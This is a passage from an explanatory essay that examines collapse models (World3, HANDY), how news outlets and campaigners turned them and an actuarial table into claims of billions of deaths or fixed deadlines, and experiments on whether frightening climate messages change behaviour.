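| Human welfare | −4% | −2% | −1% | −1% |
| Resources (four comparisons) | −15 to 15% | −15 to 15% | −15 to 16% | −15 to 16% |

The four runs are nearly the same until two of them collapse, one declines moderately and one levels off. BAU and BAU2 even have identical resource curves, because they differ only in the amount of resources and Herrington measured the share remaining. CT ranked first for welfare only because its 40% error in the rate of change was within the 50% limit, while the errors for BAU2 and SW were 62% and 67%. Herrington warns that another year of data could change such results.

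The best-fitting run, CT, also assumes that pollution emissions fall by 10% between 2000 and 2020, but emissions of carbon dioxide, the main pollutant she used, rose over that period.

Suppose someone gives collapse a 10% chance before seeing the data up to 2020. If those data are equally likely whether or not a collapse follows, the chance remains 10%, however well the collapse run fits them. Only data on which the runs differ can change it. Herrington accepts that World3 does not settle whether a collapse will follow. She is more confident that growth will stop, because it stops within about a decade in both of the closest runs. But that halt was also still in the future, so her data could not test it.

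She describes the pollution crisis in BAU2 as the equivalent of climate change, which is a loose comparison. Turner represented pollution by the concentration of carbon dioxide above 300 parts per million. The total concentration was about 326 in 1970, so 40 times that year's pollution would mean roughly 1,300 parts per million, more than the atmosphere would reach by 2100 even under the High climate scenario. Warming can do serious harm at much lower concentrations, but the evidence for that comes from climate and impact research, not from World3.

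In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) tried many values for each of 35 settings in World3, kept whichever reduced the error most, and repeated the process. This lowered the combined error for eight variables from BAU's 0.332 to 0.272. BAU2's error was 0.347, slightly higher than BAU's, whereas Herrington had ranked BAU2 above BAU.

Some of the new settings are more realistic than the old ones. The average life of industrial capital, for example, rises from 2 years to 15. But the share of working-age people in the labour force rises from 75% to 102%, which is impossible, and the delay before pollution does harm grows from 20 years to 116. The error for human welfare doubles. An algorithm that adjusts so many settings to match a few smooth curves can improve the overall fit without making the model more accurate about the world.

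In the recalibrated run, resource depletion causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030. Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on the timing of the peak. They consider the model valid only for the "rising edge" of its curves, because people would reorganise their economies during a collapse, while World3 keeps the relationships between its variables fixed. They also point to recent falls in education and human development and a rise in the death rate, but these date from around the Covid-19 pandemic, which World3 cannot simulate.

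### From a data check to collapse by 2040

Popular accounts reported Herrington's comparison as an MIT prediction that society would collapse by 2040. The original model came from MIT, but it was almost 50 years old. Herrington began her work as a master's thesis at Harvard and said she did the update out of curiosity about the data.

The 2040 date seems to come from adding two intervals. According to a Guardian article of July 2021, quoted by the forum user TADEAS, growth could end at the close of the decade and collapse could come about ten years later "in worst case scenarios". But CT, one of the two runs that fitted best, has no collapse. Herrington called its assumptions about technology "highly optimistic", yet she left open whether the decline would be a collapse. A headline with only the date and MIT's name omits the worst-case condition and the milder alternative.

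Live Science ran its article under the headline *Society is right on track for a global collapse*, but explained in the text that "collapse" meant decades of falling living standards, not the end of the human race. The Club of Rome, which had commissioned the original study, titled its post about Herrington's paper *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), even though Meadows and colleagues had been careful not to call their runs forecasts.

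### HANDY's four equations

Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, started from a standard model of wolves and rabbits, in which the wolves multiply, eat most of the rabbits and then starve. In HANDY, people are the predators and nature is the prey. Unlike wolves, people can store wealth, and a small elite may consume most of it. With C for commoners, E for elites, N for nature and W for stored wealth, the equations are:

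- Commoners: dC/dt = (b − m) × C
- Elites: dE/dt = (b′ − m′) × E
- Nature: dN/dt = γ × N × (λ − N) − δ × C × N
- Wealth: dW/dt = δ × C × N − f × s × C − f × κ × s × E

Each left-hand side is a rate of change. The letters b and m are the birth and death rates of commoners, and b′ and m′ are the same rates for elites. Nature regrows at a rate set by γ, up to a maximum of λ. Only commoners work, and δ measures how much of nature each of them turns into wealth. A commoner normally consumes a subsistence wage, s, and an elite consumes κ times as much.

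The factor f is 1 while there is enough wealth to pay everyone and falls towards zero as wealth runs out. The death rate is 1% a year for well-fed people and rises to 7% for those with nothing to eat. If elites consume 100 times as much as commoners, they don't go hungry until f drops below 0.01.

In one HANDY run that reaches a steady state, society starts with 100 commoners and no elites, a birth rate of 3% and a moderate rate of depletion. The population grows by 2% a year at first and levels off at 75,000. Nature stabilises at half its maximum, the level at which it regrows fastest, and people take exactly as much as grows back.

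Motesharrei and colleagues call this a "soft landing", but in the model it leaves everyone living on two-thirds of the subsistence wage. The birth rate is fixed at 3%, so the population stops growing only when wages fall low enough to raise the death rate to 3%.

A second run uses the same settings but adds an elite population that starts at 0.001 people and consumes 100 times as much per person as commoners. For about 500 years the two runs look almost the same. But the elites never go hungry, so their population keeps growing by 2% a year. By year 500 there are about 20 of them, who want as much as 2,000 commoners. By year 700 there would be over 1,000, who want more than all 75,000 commoners together. The commoners starve, production stops, and the elites die out after them. Nature then recovers fully.

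An observer in year 400 could not have told from the population figures which of the two societies would collapse. The date of the collapse also depends on the elite's initial size, which is arbitrary. If the elite started at 0.1 people instead of 0.001, it would reach the same size about 230 years sooner.

A society in HANDY can collapse without inequality. With no elites, commoners who deplete nature at 5.5 times the moderate rate exhaust it and die out.

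### What the models can establish

World3 and HANDY show that growth, delay and overuse can cause a society to collapse without a war, an asteroid or any other outside shock. This refutes the idea that growth must slow gently as it approaches a limit. To estimate the probability of collapse, researchers would need to know how likely each model setting is and whether the equations still hold in a crisis. They would also need accurate starting values to predict when it would happen.

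Motesharrei and colleagues say that HANDY is for "thought experiments" and does not describe actual individual cases. Yet they write that the unequal runs most closely reflect today's world, and that collapse is "difficult to avoid" in them. That conclusion depends heavily on the model's fixed rates. An unequal society in HANDY can reach equilibrium only if the birth rates of the two classes satisfy an exact equation. In the paper's example, the commoners' birth rate is 6.5%, and the equations imply that they live on a twelfth of the subsistence wage. Inequality also stays constant throughout a run, which Motesharrei and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. In reality, governments can raise taxes, workers can strike and families can have fewer children.

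The anthropologist Joseph Tainter, known for his work on past collapses, called HANDY's account of how civilisations fall "flawed" and its concept of collapse imprecise. Rodrigo Castro of ETH Zurich and his colleagues offered a sensible but modest defence of the model as a teaching tool that behaves much like World3 and is far easier to understand.

Later researchers have filled some of the gaps. In *Population collapse in Elite-dominated societies* (2019), Akhavan and Yorke looked for conditions under which they could prove mathematically that both classes die out, instead of relying on simulations. *Modeling the effects of natural disasters, wars, and migrations on sustainability* (2024) adds random shocks for pre-industrial societies but drops the division into elites and commoners. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) adds resources that don't grow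 back, which the original model grouped with forests, fish and wind. None of these extensions gives a probability of collapse in the real world.

*Modeling sustainability* (2016), by HANDY's creators and other researchers, called for models in which human society and the Earth system affect each other in both directions. Climate scenarios lack this feedback, and HANDY itself is too simple to fill the gap. Earth4All, a successor to World3 published in 2022, has separate regions and a measure of social tension, and puts more emphasis on climate. According to Nebel and colleagues, its creators no longer focus on scenarios in which the main variables fall sharply. In one of the model's two main scenarios, wellbeing declines as warming and social tension increase, and in the other, new policies prevent this.

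### How HANDY became a NASA prediction

On 14 March 2014, before the HANDY paper was published, the journalist Nafeez Ahmed wrote about it on his Guardian blog under the headline "Nasa-funded study: industrial civilisation headed for 'irreversible collapse'?" *NASA-Funded Study* (Ahmed, 2014) began by describing the work as "sponsored by Nasa's Goddard Space Flight Center". *NASA Clarifies Its Role in Civilization-Collapse Study* (Wall, 2014) reported that people had shared the post more than 113,000 times on Facebook within a week.

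Other outlets dropped the question mark and presented NASA as the study's author rather than its funder. Kloor's *About that Popular Guardian Story on the Collapse of Industrial Civilization* lists headlines such as the *New York Post*'s "NASA Predicts the End of Western Civilization". Kloor found that the articles essentially repeated Ahmed's post, which had quoted no independent experts, and that none of the reporters seemed to have contacted the researchers. Raeburn collected another headline for MIT's science journalism tracker, "NASA Study: Civilization Doomed to Collapse Soon", but HANDY contains no calendar dates and so gives no basis for "soon".

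NASA responded on 20 March that the paper "was not solicited, directed or reviewed by NASA" and that the agency did not endorse its conclusions. The researchers had worked independently, using tools developed for a separate NASA project.

The paper does acknowledge partial support from a NASA grant, and the research centre where Motesharrei worked confirmed that some of this "minor support" had gone into HANDY's mathematics. In The Guardian's *Did Nasa fund 'civilisation collapse' study, or not?* (2014), Ahmed defended "Nasa-funded" on these grounds and complained that others had turned it into "Nasa study". He was right about the grant, but his headline had paired the agency's name with a question about "irreversible collapse" and had not mentioned that NASA neither ordered nor checked the work. In an amended version, he called the study "partly-sponsored" and explained that the researchers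 had conducted it independently.

When the paper came out, the researchers' own institution, SESYNC, emphasised the opposite result. Its *New Model Shows Moderate Resource Use & Reduced Economic Inequality* announced that societies can reach a sustainable steady state if they avoid extreme inequality and overusing nature. Some HANDY runs support this.

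## How claims of billions of deaths and fixed deadlines arose

HANDY does simulate a collapse, regardless of how newspapers reported it. Since 2025, campaigners have spread the claim that four billion people will die at 3 °C of warming. This claim comes from a table in which a group of actuaries and scientists defined how bad a disaster would have to be to count as "extreme", rather than from a model.

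### Four billion deaths at 3 °C

Actuaries calculate risks for insurers and pension funds. Their British professional body, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, published a report with the University of Exeter in January 2025. In it, Trust, Saye and colleagues (2025), in *Planetary Solvency*, propose that governments watch the planet the way a regulator watches an insurer that might go bankrupt. An appendix sorts possible harm into five grades. It has columns for nature and society as well as these three:

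| Grade | Loss of output | Deaths | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 50% or more | Over 4 billion | 3 °C or more by 2050 |
| Catastrophic | 25% or more | Over 2 billion | 2 °C or more by 2050 |
| Decimation | 10% or more | Over 800 million | Limited to 2 °C by 2050 |
| Severe | 5% or more | Over 400 million | Limited to 1.5 °C by 2050, after overshoot |
| Limited | 1% or more | Over 80 million | Below 1.5 °C by 2050 |

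Many readers took the top row to mean that 3 °C of warming would kill four billion people. The lower rows rule out that reading, because if each row described cause and effect, 400 million people would die even with warming held to 1.5 °C, and the mildest outcome in the table would still kill 80 million.

The columns in the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Planetary Solvency* are separate scales. A clarification on the report's web page compares them to hospital triage, where a very high temperature and a failing organ may both count as "critical" although one need not cause the other.

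The death figures are percentages of a world population of eight billion. Trust and colleagues adapted their scale from *Climate Endgame*, in which Kemp and colleagues had set thresholds of 10% and 25% of humanity, and added further grades. *Planetary Solvency* (Trust, 2024), published in the magazine *The European Actuary*, had an earlier version of almost the same table, with "> 2 billion deaths" in both of the top rows, although the first was labelled 50% and the second 25%. A month later the top row had four billion, which is half of eight billion. This suggests that the figure was calculated from the percentage, since doubling a modelled death toll would have taken new research.

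In *Could Four Billion People Die at 3°C?* (2026), the Australian climate writer David Spratt tried to trace the number. He reports that a colleague heard it came from *Climate Endgame*, but that Kemp denied forecasting any deaths there. Both accounts can be true, because the paper gave thresholds for deaths but no forecast. Spratt suspects that the team copied its death percentages from the column for lost economic output. He objects that output in the United States fell by 30% in the Great Depression without any rise in the death rate. The percentages in the two columns do match in every row, but Kemp's paper had already used 10% and 25% as death thresholds, so the team may instead have copied the death percentages into the output column.

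In climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-Check*, the climate scientist David Armstrong McKay writes that one of the team's co-authors agreed that the death figures were not based on any scientific analysis.

### How far the report invited the misreading

Trust and colleagues call the table "illustrative", and the copy now on the institute's website describes it as a way of ranking impacts, "not a prediction or central scenario". They left deaths out of their assessment for 2050 because they found very little research to base an estimate on. They also point out that the world is already at "severe" for climate but still at "limited" for deaths, so the rows do not move together.

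Other parts of the report, and the institute's publicity for it, give the opposite impression. The institute's one-page summary, *Planetary Solvency* (2025), defines "Catastrophic impacts" in a list that includes 2 °C of warming and more than two billion deaths. Just above that list, it describes mass mortality as likely if the risks go unchecked, and it also calls catastrophic or extreme impacts "eminently plausible". A minister who read only this page would reasonably conclude that two billion deaths were plausible at 2 °C.

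In the full report, Trust and colleagues rate catastrophic warming (2 °C) before 2050 as "highly likely" and extreme warming (3 °C) as "possible to likely". On their scale, "highly likely" means at least 90%, and "possible to likely" means between 40 and 90%.

The second of those is far too high. Trust and colleagues put the current rate of warming at 0.26 °C per decade, which would raise warming from about 1.5 °C in 2025 to a little over 2.1 °C in 2050. Reaching 3 °C by then would take 0.6 °C per decade. The IPCC's best estimate for mid-century was 2.4 °C even under SSP5-8.5, the worst-case scenario that has since been retired. The report therefore made the top row's temperature look fairly probable, and anyone who read across that row saw what looked like a forecast of four billion deaths within 25 years.

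Trust and colleagues tried to prevent this misreading by writing that a catastrophic level of warming doesn't mean an "immediate" catastrophe in deaths, but that wording could suggest that the deaths come later. The institute is much firmer in its clarification, where it tells people to read down each column and never across, and adds that it would be inaccurate to call four billion deaths at 3 °C a projection. That is the right way to read the table, but the institute doesn't mention that its own summary had put the columns into one list.

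The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2025) gave no death toll in its press release, but it warned of "mass mortality" and led with a possible 50% loss of world output between 2070 and 2090. Trust said in the release that the team's method "shows" this loss, and the University of Exeter's *Risk-informed policies needed to avoid climate meltdown* later said the team had "predicted" it.

The 50% figure also has a weak basis. Spratt traces it to the institute's 2023 report *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios*, where it comes from a curve that could give 30% or 80% instead, depending on the warming at which output is assumed to fall to zero. The report also argues that at 4 °C most assets would become uninsurable and the economy would cease to exist. Spratt found that its only footnote for this claim leads to one insurance executive's remarks about basement shops in New York and Mumbai.

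### From the table to a campaign

The Guardian's *Global economy could face 50% loss in GDP between 2070 and 2090*, published the day the report came out, changed the report's meaning. It said that at 3 °C or more by 2050 "there could be more than 4 billion deaths", along with failing states and extinctions, treating the top row of the table as one scenario. In the next sentence, Trust says that there was no realistic plan "to avoid this scenario", which seems to refer to the four billion deaths. In the press release, nearly the same words follow a passage about climate targets that accept the risk of tipping points.

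The Guardian kept the word "could" and the condition that warming reaches 3 °C by 2050, but other outlets soon dropped both. The Asia Business Daily cited the Guardian story under the headline *If This Continues, 4 Billion Will Die... 'Earth Bankruptcy' Scenario Emerges*, which replaced "could" with "will". In New Zealand, B2B News (2025) described the world as "on track" for 3 °C or more by 2050. By contrast, *Actuaries highlight the increasing risk of Planetary Insolvency*, a summary by the British Government Actuary's Department of a report that one of its own actuaries had co-written, does not mention deaths.

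Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the protest groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, built a campaign on the number, called 4 Billion Dead, which began in March 2026. According to Armstrong McKay, Hallam has attributed the number to "the British insurance sector" and called it "the minimum". He has also said that the court took it as an "agreed fact" in a trial of Just Stop Oil activists that ended in acquittals. Simmens (2026) announced the campaign's launch to an online climate group in *4BD Launch Event*, while admitting to being no great fan of such claims.

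The claim that four billion deaths is "the minimum" comes from misreading a symbol. In a table of grades, "> 4 billion" marks where the top category begins and doesn't estimate how many people would die. *4 Billion Dead* (2026), by Media Lens, a British group that criticises the press, likewise turned it into an estimate of "at least" four billion deaths. The group complained that newspapers had barely covered the figure, and noted that it appeared only in an appendix on page 32. The obvious explanation is that the figure was never a finding. Media Lens also cites a study to show that 3 °C by 2050 is plausible, but that study implies about 3.25 °C by 2100.

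Spratt explained the number's origin to people working on the campaign, but "the die had been cast". His article and Armstrong McKay's both appeared in August 2026, yet Hallam (2026), in *The 4 Billion Dead September International Public Call*, still told supporters that the report predicted "at least 4 billion deaths at 3C of global warming". The campaign's home page, 4 Billion Dead's *There are no words*, reproduces the table and says the world is on track for 3 °C by 2050. Armstrong McKay writes that this date rests on an outlying estimate that extends the last few years' warming in a straight line.

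### Whether the number could be right anyway

Spratt considers whether the figure of four billion deaths could be close to the truth even though it has no basis. He cites a review by Joshua Pearce and Richard Parncutt, who estimate one early death for every 1,000 tons of carbon burned. At 2 °C of warming, this gives about a billion deaths over a century or so, with a range of 300 million to three billion. Spratt scales the range up to 3 °C and gets 450 million to 4.5 billion, which puts four billion near the top of the range.

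The rule assumes that every ton does equal harm, as Spratt points out. Multiplying the deaths from one additional ton by every ton ever burned would also give far too many deaths. In *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021), the economist Daniel Bressler estimated one extra death by 2100 for every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide added in 2020. That is about 1,200 tonnes of carbon, close to Pearce and Parncutt's figure. Yet Bressler's total for the century, in a scenario that passes 4 °C, was 83 million deaths. The two results are compatible because he calculated the harm from one additional tonne in a world already heading for great heat.

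Bressler's total covers only some causes of death and leaves out war and state failure, so no one can use it to derive or rule out a death toll in the billions.

The slogan also doesn't specify a time period. Four billion deaths over 50 years would average 80 million a year, more than the number of people who now die each year from all causes, while the same toll over a thousand years would average four million a year. Spratt suspects that a toll this large would be spread over centuries, as the sea slowly floods coasts and deltas. He calls the related figure of two billion deaths at 2 °C "simply not credible", since the world could reach that temperature around 2040.

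### The misquoted billion

In May 2019 the Guardian misquoted Johan Rockström, the director of the Potsdam Institute, as saying it was hard to see how a world 4 °C warmer could accommodate "a billion people or even half of that". He had said "eight billion people or maybe even half of that", and the newspaper later corrected the quotation. "A billion" and "eight billion" sound almost the same, but the error implied that such a world would have room for at most an eighth of humanity, when Rockström had doubted that it would have room for everyone, or perhaps even half.

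That August, Hallam told the BBC that science predicts the "slaughter, death, and starvation of 6 billion people this century". Science Feedback's *Prediction by Extinction Rebellion's Roger Hallam* found no published study that predicted anything like this and no credible mechanism for it. Climate Code Red (2019), the blog that later published Spratt's article, defended Hallam by citing a misquotation of Rockström.

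Even as misquoted, Rockström's remark did not support Hallam's claim. Rockström was giving a personal judgement about how many people the world could feed and house at 4 °C of warming, which is unlikely by 2100. Hallam turned the shortfall into deaths, although a population can also shrink because people have fewer children. He also added "this century" and left out the temperature. Armstrong McKay lists several other scientists' remarks about billions of people and finds that none came from an empirical analysis.

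### Civilisation ending in 2050

Another famous claim comes from *Existential climate-related security risk*, which Spratt wrote with Ian Dunlop, a former coal industry executive. The Breakthrough National Centre for Climate Restoration, a small think tank in Melbourne, published it in May 2019. It describes a world in which governments do too little, emissions do not peak until 2030 and warming reaches 3 °C by 2050. Spratt and Dunlop presented this as the kind of scenario military planners use, and drew on an earlier one by American security analysts.

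The key phrase, a "high likelihood of human civilisation coming to an end", refers in the paper to "high-end scenarios" whose damage is too great to model. In June, Vice put the phrase in a headline with the date 2050. Nafeez Ahmed, whose blog post had made HANDY famous five years earlier, wrote the article. Live Science went further with the headline "Human Civilization Will Crumble by 2050", followed by the condition that we fail to stop climate change now. Science Feedback reviewed one story's claim that civilisation had 30 years left and judged it speculative and unsupported by evidence.

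Headline writers took a likelihood that Spratt and Dunlop had given for the most extreme outcomes and applied it to a calendar year. Spratt and Dunlop made that easy by putting it in a passage about 2050. They also described an unlikely path without saying how unlikely it was.

Their scenario itself has 55% of the world's people facing more than 20 days a year of lethal heat, which it wrongly describes as "beyond the threshold of human survivability". *Global risk of deadly heat* (2017), by Camilo Mora and colleagues, set a threshold of this kind by identifying the combinations of heat and humidity common to past heatwaves in which people had died. About 30% of the world's population, more than two billion people, already lived with such conditions for at least 20 days a year, and nearly all of them survived. Mora's threshold marks weather in which some people die, especially the old and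 the ill, so calling it the limit of survival wrongly implies that everyone exposed would die.

### Twelve years

In October 2018 the IPCC published a special report on 1.5 °C of warming. In its pathways that keep warming at or close to that level, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Because 2030 was twelve years away, the Guardian wrote in its headline the day the report came out that the world had "12 years to limit climate change catastrophe".

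The IPCC had described what limiting warming to 1.5 °C would require, but it had not found that catastrophe begins if the world misses that goal. It compared warming of 1.5 °C with 2 °C and found more harm at the higher level. Coral reefs, for example, decline by 70 to 90% at 1.5 °C and by more than 99% at 2 °C. These findings are a strong reason to stop warming as early as possible, but they don't identify a date after which stopping it becomes pointless.

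The headline was defensible if "catastrophe" meant warming above 1.5 °C, but the versions that followed were not. In January 2019 the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that young people felt "the world is going to end in 12 years" if nobody dealt with climate change. She later said that only a fool would take this literally, but many people did, including opponents who welcomed a date they could hold her to.

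Myles Allen, a physicist who had helped write the IPCC report, asked campaigners that April to stop saying that something terrible would happen in 2030. He pointed out that the IPCC draws no line at 1.5 °C beyond which "climate dragons" live. He was right to worry about what people would think when the date arrived. Emissions in 2025 were close to a record high, so a cut of 45% by 2030 is now almost impossible. Anyone who learned the slogan will have to conclude in 2030 either that it is too late or that the scientists were wrong, though the report supports neither conclusion.

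People were making dated warnings of this kind long before 2018. In *Apocalypse now? Communicating extreme forecasts* (2021), David Rode and Paul Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970 and found that the dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020. An expired date doesn't always refute a prediction. Someone who says that a disaster will be unavoidable unless emissions fall by 2000 may mean a disaster in 2150. But the public remembers the year, and listeners can't check whether the later disaster has become unavoidable.

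### "The Uninhabitable Earth"

In July 2017 *New York* magazine published "The Uninhabitable Earth", an essay by David Wallace-Wells about famine, plagues and unbearable heat. It became the most-read article in the magazine's history. The title is more extreme than the text, which says that "parts of the Earth" will probably become close to uninhabitable by the end of the century if people don't change how they live.

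Wallace-Wells told readers that he wasn't making predictions and called the essay a portrait of "where the planet is heading absent aggressive action". In scenario terms, that is a baseline, and he used RCP8.5 as his. He wrote that the IPCC expected about 4 °C by the start of the next century if the world stayed on its present course, and that the upper end of the range reached 8 °C. The meaning of RCP8.5 had changed before he began to write, and by 2017 much of the scientific literature was already presenting it as business as usual. A careful journalist who read the abstracts could easily have believed the same.

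Several climate scientists criticised the essay at once. Michael Mann, then at Pennsylvania State University, said that it overstated the evidence in places and that its picture of doom could discourage people from acting. The magazine soon published an annotated version with sources for the claims. Most of the individual findings were real, but together they depended on a path that the world was unlikely to take. Fact-checking can do little about this kind of error, because each finding can still match its source.

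By 2022 Wallace-Wells had publicly changed his mind. In "Beyond Catastrophe", for the *New York Times Magazine*, he wrote that warming this century would most likely be between 2 and 3 °C, though he still expected great suffering.

He also wrote that the world had cut expected warming "almost in half" in five years, thanks to cheap renewable energy, political pressure and policy. Like those who credited climate policy with the end of RCP8.5, he treated the retired scenario as an earlier forecast, though he did now expect a much better future than he once had. He and Hausfather returned to the subject in their disputed 2026 essay.

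### Four recurring errors

A claim such as "Three billion people will die by 2050" can arise without anyone lying. Suppose a study finds that if the world warmed by 4 °C, three billion people would live where the heat exceeds a danger level on some days of the year. A reporter writes that 4 °C "would put three billion lives at risk", which is still fair. A campaigner then writes that 4 °C would kill three billion, treating exposure as death. Someone else leaves out the 4 °C because it makes the sentence clumsy, so the deaths no longer appear to depend on that much warming. Finally, a speaker who wants urgency adds the date, perhaps from another paragraph.

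The fourth error is to *read a threshold as an estimate*. It produced the claim of four billion deaths, and it also led people to treat the IPCC's 1.5 °C goal as a point beyond which catastrophe comes abruptly. It is probably the hardest error to notice, because the number and the source are both correct and only the table's purpose is misread.

Leaving out the condition a projection depends on usually distorts the odds most. If the chance of 4 °C by 2100 is between 3 and 6%, presenting the effects of that warming as certain overstates their probability by a factor of 17 to 33, even if the impact study is perfect. People who attached the 2040 date to World3 also left out the condition.

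### Which research reaches the news

It is hard to say how common these errors are, because the best-known studies of news coverage count topics and themes and do not compare each article's claims with its source. They do show what kind of story the press prefers.

James Painter of Oxford's Reuters Institute studied about 350 newspaper articles from six countries for *Climate Change in the Media* (2013). More than 80% described climate change as a disaster or potential disaster, and nearly as many mentioned scientific uncertainty. Only about a quarter used explicit risk language, such as odds or probabilities. If that still holds, readers often learn that a disaster is possible and that scientists are unsure, but seldom how likely it is. Galiani and colleagues found that newspapers tilt towards severe findings, which would add to the problem.

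Selection begins when news outlets choose which studies to cover. In *The climate change research that makes the front page* (2023), Marie-Elodie Perga and colleagues examined 51,230 scientific papers on climate change from 2020 and compared the 100 that received the most media attention with a random sample. News outlets favoured natural science from a few prestigious journals, especially work on large global changes by the end of the century. Research on social and technical responses got much less attention. This preference for large changes by 2100 probably also favours high-emission scenarios, because they produce the largest changes.

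Exaggerated claims sometimes appear in press releases before they appear in the news. Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases about health research from British universities with the studies behind them and the news stories that followed. When a press release claimed a cause where the study had found only a correlation, 81% of the stories did so too, compared with 18% when the release was careful. These findings are limited to health research and can't show that the releases caused the errors, but they suggest that universities and institutes could prevent many misreadings before reporters get involved. The actuaries' press release was careful about deaths in one respect, since it left out the figure of four billion, but that figure appeared in an appendix beside a temperature and a date.

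## Experiments on whether frightening messages change behaviour

Many campaigners argue that frightening people about climate change makes them act. Critics such as Michael Mann reply that messages of doom discourage people. Researchers can test both claims by giving a frightening text to a randomly chosen group and comparing its behaviour with that of other people. In one very large experiment, the group that read the frightening text was more willing to share climate information online but did less work to plant trees.

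### When fear should work

A fear appeal describes a threat and usually recommends a way to avoid it. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*, a trial of warnings about alcohol, names the extended parallel process model as one of the most widely used theories of how such messages work. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the model in 1992. In this model, readers first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or remote, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they consider whether the recommended action works and whether they could carry it out. They try to reduce the danger if they believe both, and otherwise try to reduce their fear, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the message is exaggerated.

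A smoker who sees a picture of diseased lungs may call a helpline if she thinks she can quit, or look away if she has already failed five times. People are more likely to look away from warnings about climate change, because quitting protects the smoker's own lungs, but cutting her emissions makes almost no difference to the warming she will live through. Even if she believes a climate warning completely, she could reasonably conclude that nothing she does alone will keep her safe.

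Earlier researchers had proposed an inverted U, in which moderate fear persuades people better than very weak or very strong fear. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* lists this among the theories that came before Witte's.

*Appealing to Fear* (2015), the main meta-analysis, is by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues and combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was d = 0.29, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who received the more frightening message would score higher about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. Messages worked better when they included advice on what people could do, but they had a positive effect even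 without it. The team found no conditions in which the messages backfired. These results count against the theory that fear without a remedy drives people away.

In the press release, which Medical Xpress published as *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), co-author Dolores Albarracín cautioned that the studies had compared more and less frightening material, and not necessarily frightened people with calm ones. She also advised against using fear alone, because teaching people the skills they need to change would probably work better in most cases.

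*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which Gerjo Kok and colleagues argued that fear appeals work only in very rare cases. Among health organisations, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favoured the technique, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considered it ineffective.

The dispute lasts partly because researchers seldom measure what people do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured behaviour, and in that study a frightening flipchart about tetanus did not lead to more vaccinations than a neutral one.

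The average effect of 0.29 is probably too high for climate messages. Most of the underlying research concerns health, where the person who acts also gets the benefit. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found larger effects for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, than for repeated ones. Driving less and eating less meat are habits, and changing an energy system takes years of collective effort.

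### The experiment in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023. They chose the 11 from 36 proposals they had requested from behavioural scientists around the world, keeping those that were distinct and practical. They assigned each participant at random to one of the 11 or to a control group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

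One of the 11 was a "doom and gloom" text with pictures, and participants rated their emotions before and after reading it. The passage printed in the paper follows the opening of Wallace-Wells's "The Uninhabitable Earth" almost word for word. It tells readers who worry mainly about sea level that they are "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". It warns of catastrophe but doesn't claim that civilisation will end.

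The researchers then measured four outcomes. Participants rated four statements about climate change, such as whether it is a serious threat to humanity, and nine policies, such as carbon taxes, on scales from 0 to 100. They also said whether they would post a tip on social media about cutting food emissions by eating less meat and dairy. The experiment did not measure whether they would share the frightening text itself.

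The fourth outcome was the number of pages participants completed in a deliberately boring task. Each page showed 60 numbers, and participants had to tick every one with an even first digit and an odd second digit, such as 27. For each completed page, up to eight, the researchers paid for a real tree. Participants could stop at any time without penalty, so the number of pages measures how much tedium a person will put up with for the environment. Earlier research had found that people who complete more pages also tend to donate more of their pay to environmental groups. The project funded 333,333 trees in all.

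| Outcome | Most effective text | Its effect | Effect of the doom text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Recent disasters in the reader's own region | +2.3 points | Little or none |
| Support for climate policy | Writing a letter to a future adult | +2.6 points | Little or none overall, negative among doubters |
| Willingness to share the tip | Doom text | +12.1% | +12.1% |
| Trees planted | None | No increase | Fewer trees |

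There is strong evidence that the doom text increased sharing, with a 94% credible interval of 9.8 to 14.6%. Sharing increased even among people who mostly didn't believe in climate change. But the text reduced support for climate policy among participants with low to moderate belief.

Average belief was already 85.7 out of 100, so the texts had little room to raise it. The tree task had a similar ceiling, because 53.1% of the control group completed all eight pages and could not have planted more. Across the whole sample, 50.7% completed all eight, so the 11 texts together reduced planting only slightly.

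Several of the more successful texts were frightening, so the results don't show that hope works better than fear. The text that raised belief most described deadly heatwaves and hurricanes and asked people to write about what such events would do to their own families. Another, which asked participants to write themselves a letter from 2030, raised both belief and policy support. It told them that the world could warm by up to 6.5 °C by 2100 if nothing changed, which is above the IPCC's very likely range even for SSP5-8.5. The writing task, which connected the threat to the participant's own life, may have set these two texts apart from the doom text.

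The gains from writing tasks may be somewhat inflated, though. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration* (Doell, Todorova and colleagues, 2024), which documents the data, reports that 63% of the people assigned to write to a future adult ended up in the final sample, compared with 76% for the doom text and 74% for the control group. People willing to write a long letter about the climate are probably more interested in it than average, so the letter group may have lost many of its less interested members. The doom text doesn't have this problem, because it kept about the same share of people as the control group.

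### Whether fear or lack of time reduced planting

Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that frightening texts may have made tree planting seem futile, but participants may also have had less time left for the tree task. According to Doell and colleagues, the median participant spent 213 seconds on the doom text and its questions, compared with 71 on the control passage. The tree task, which involved ticking numbers, always came last, so someone who had planned to give the survey 15 minutes had less time for the task after the longer text.

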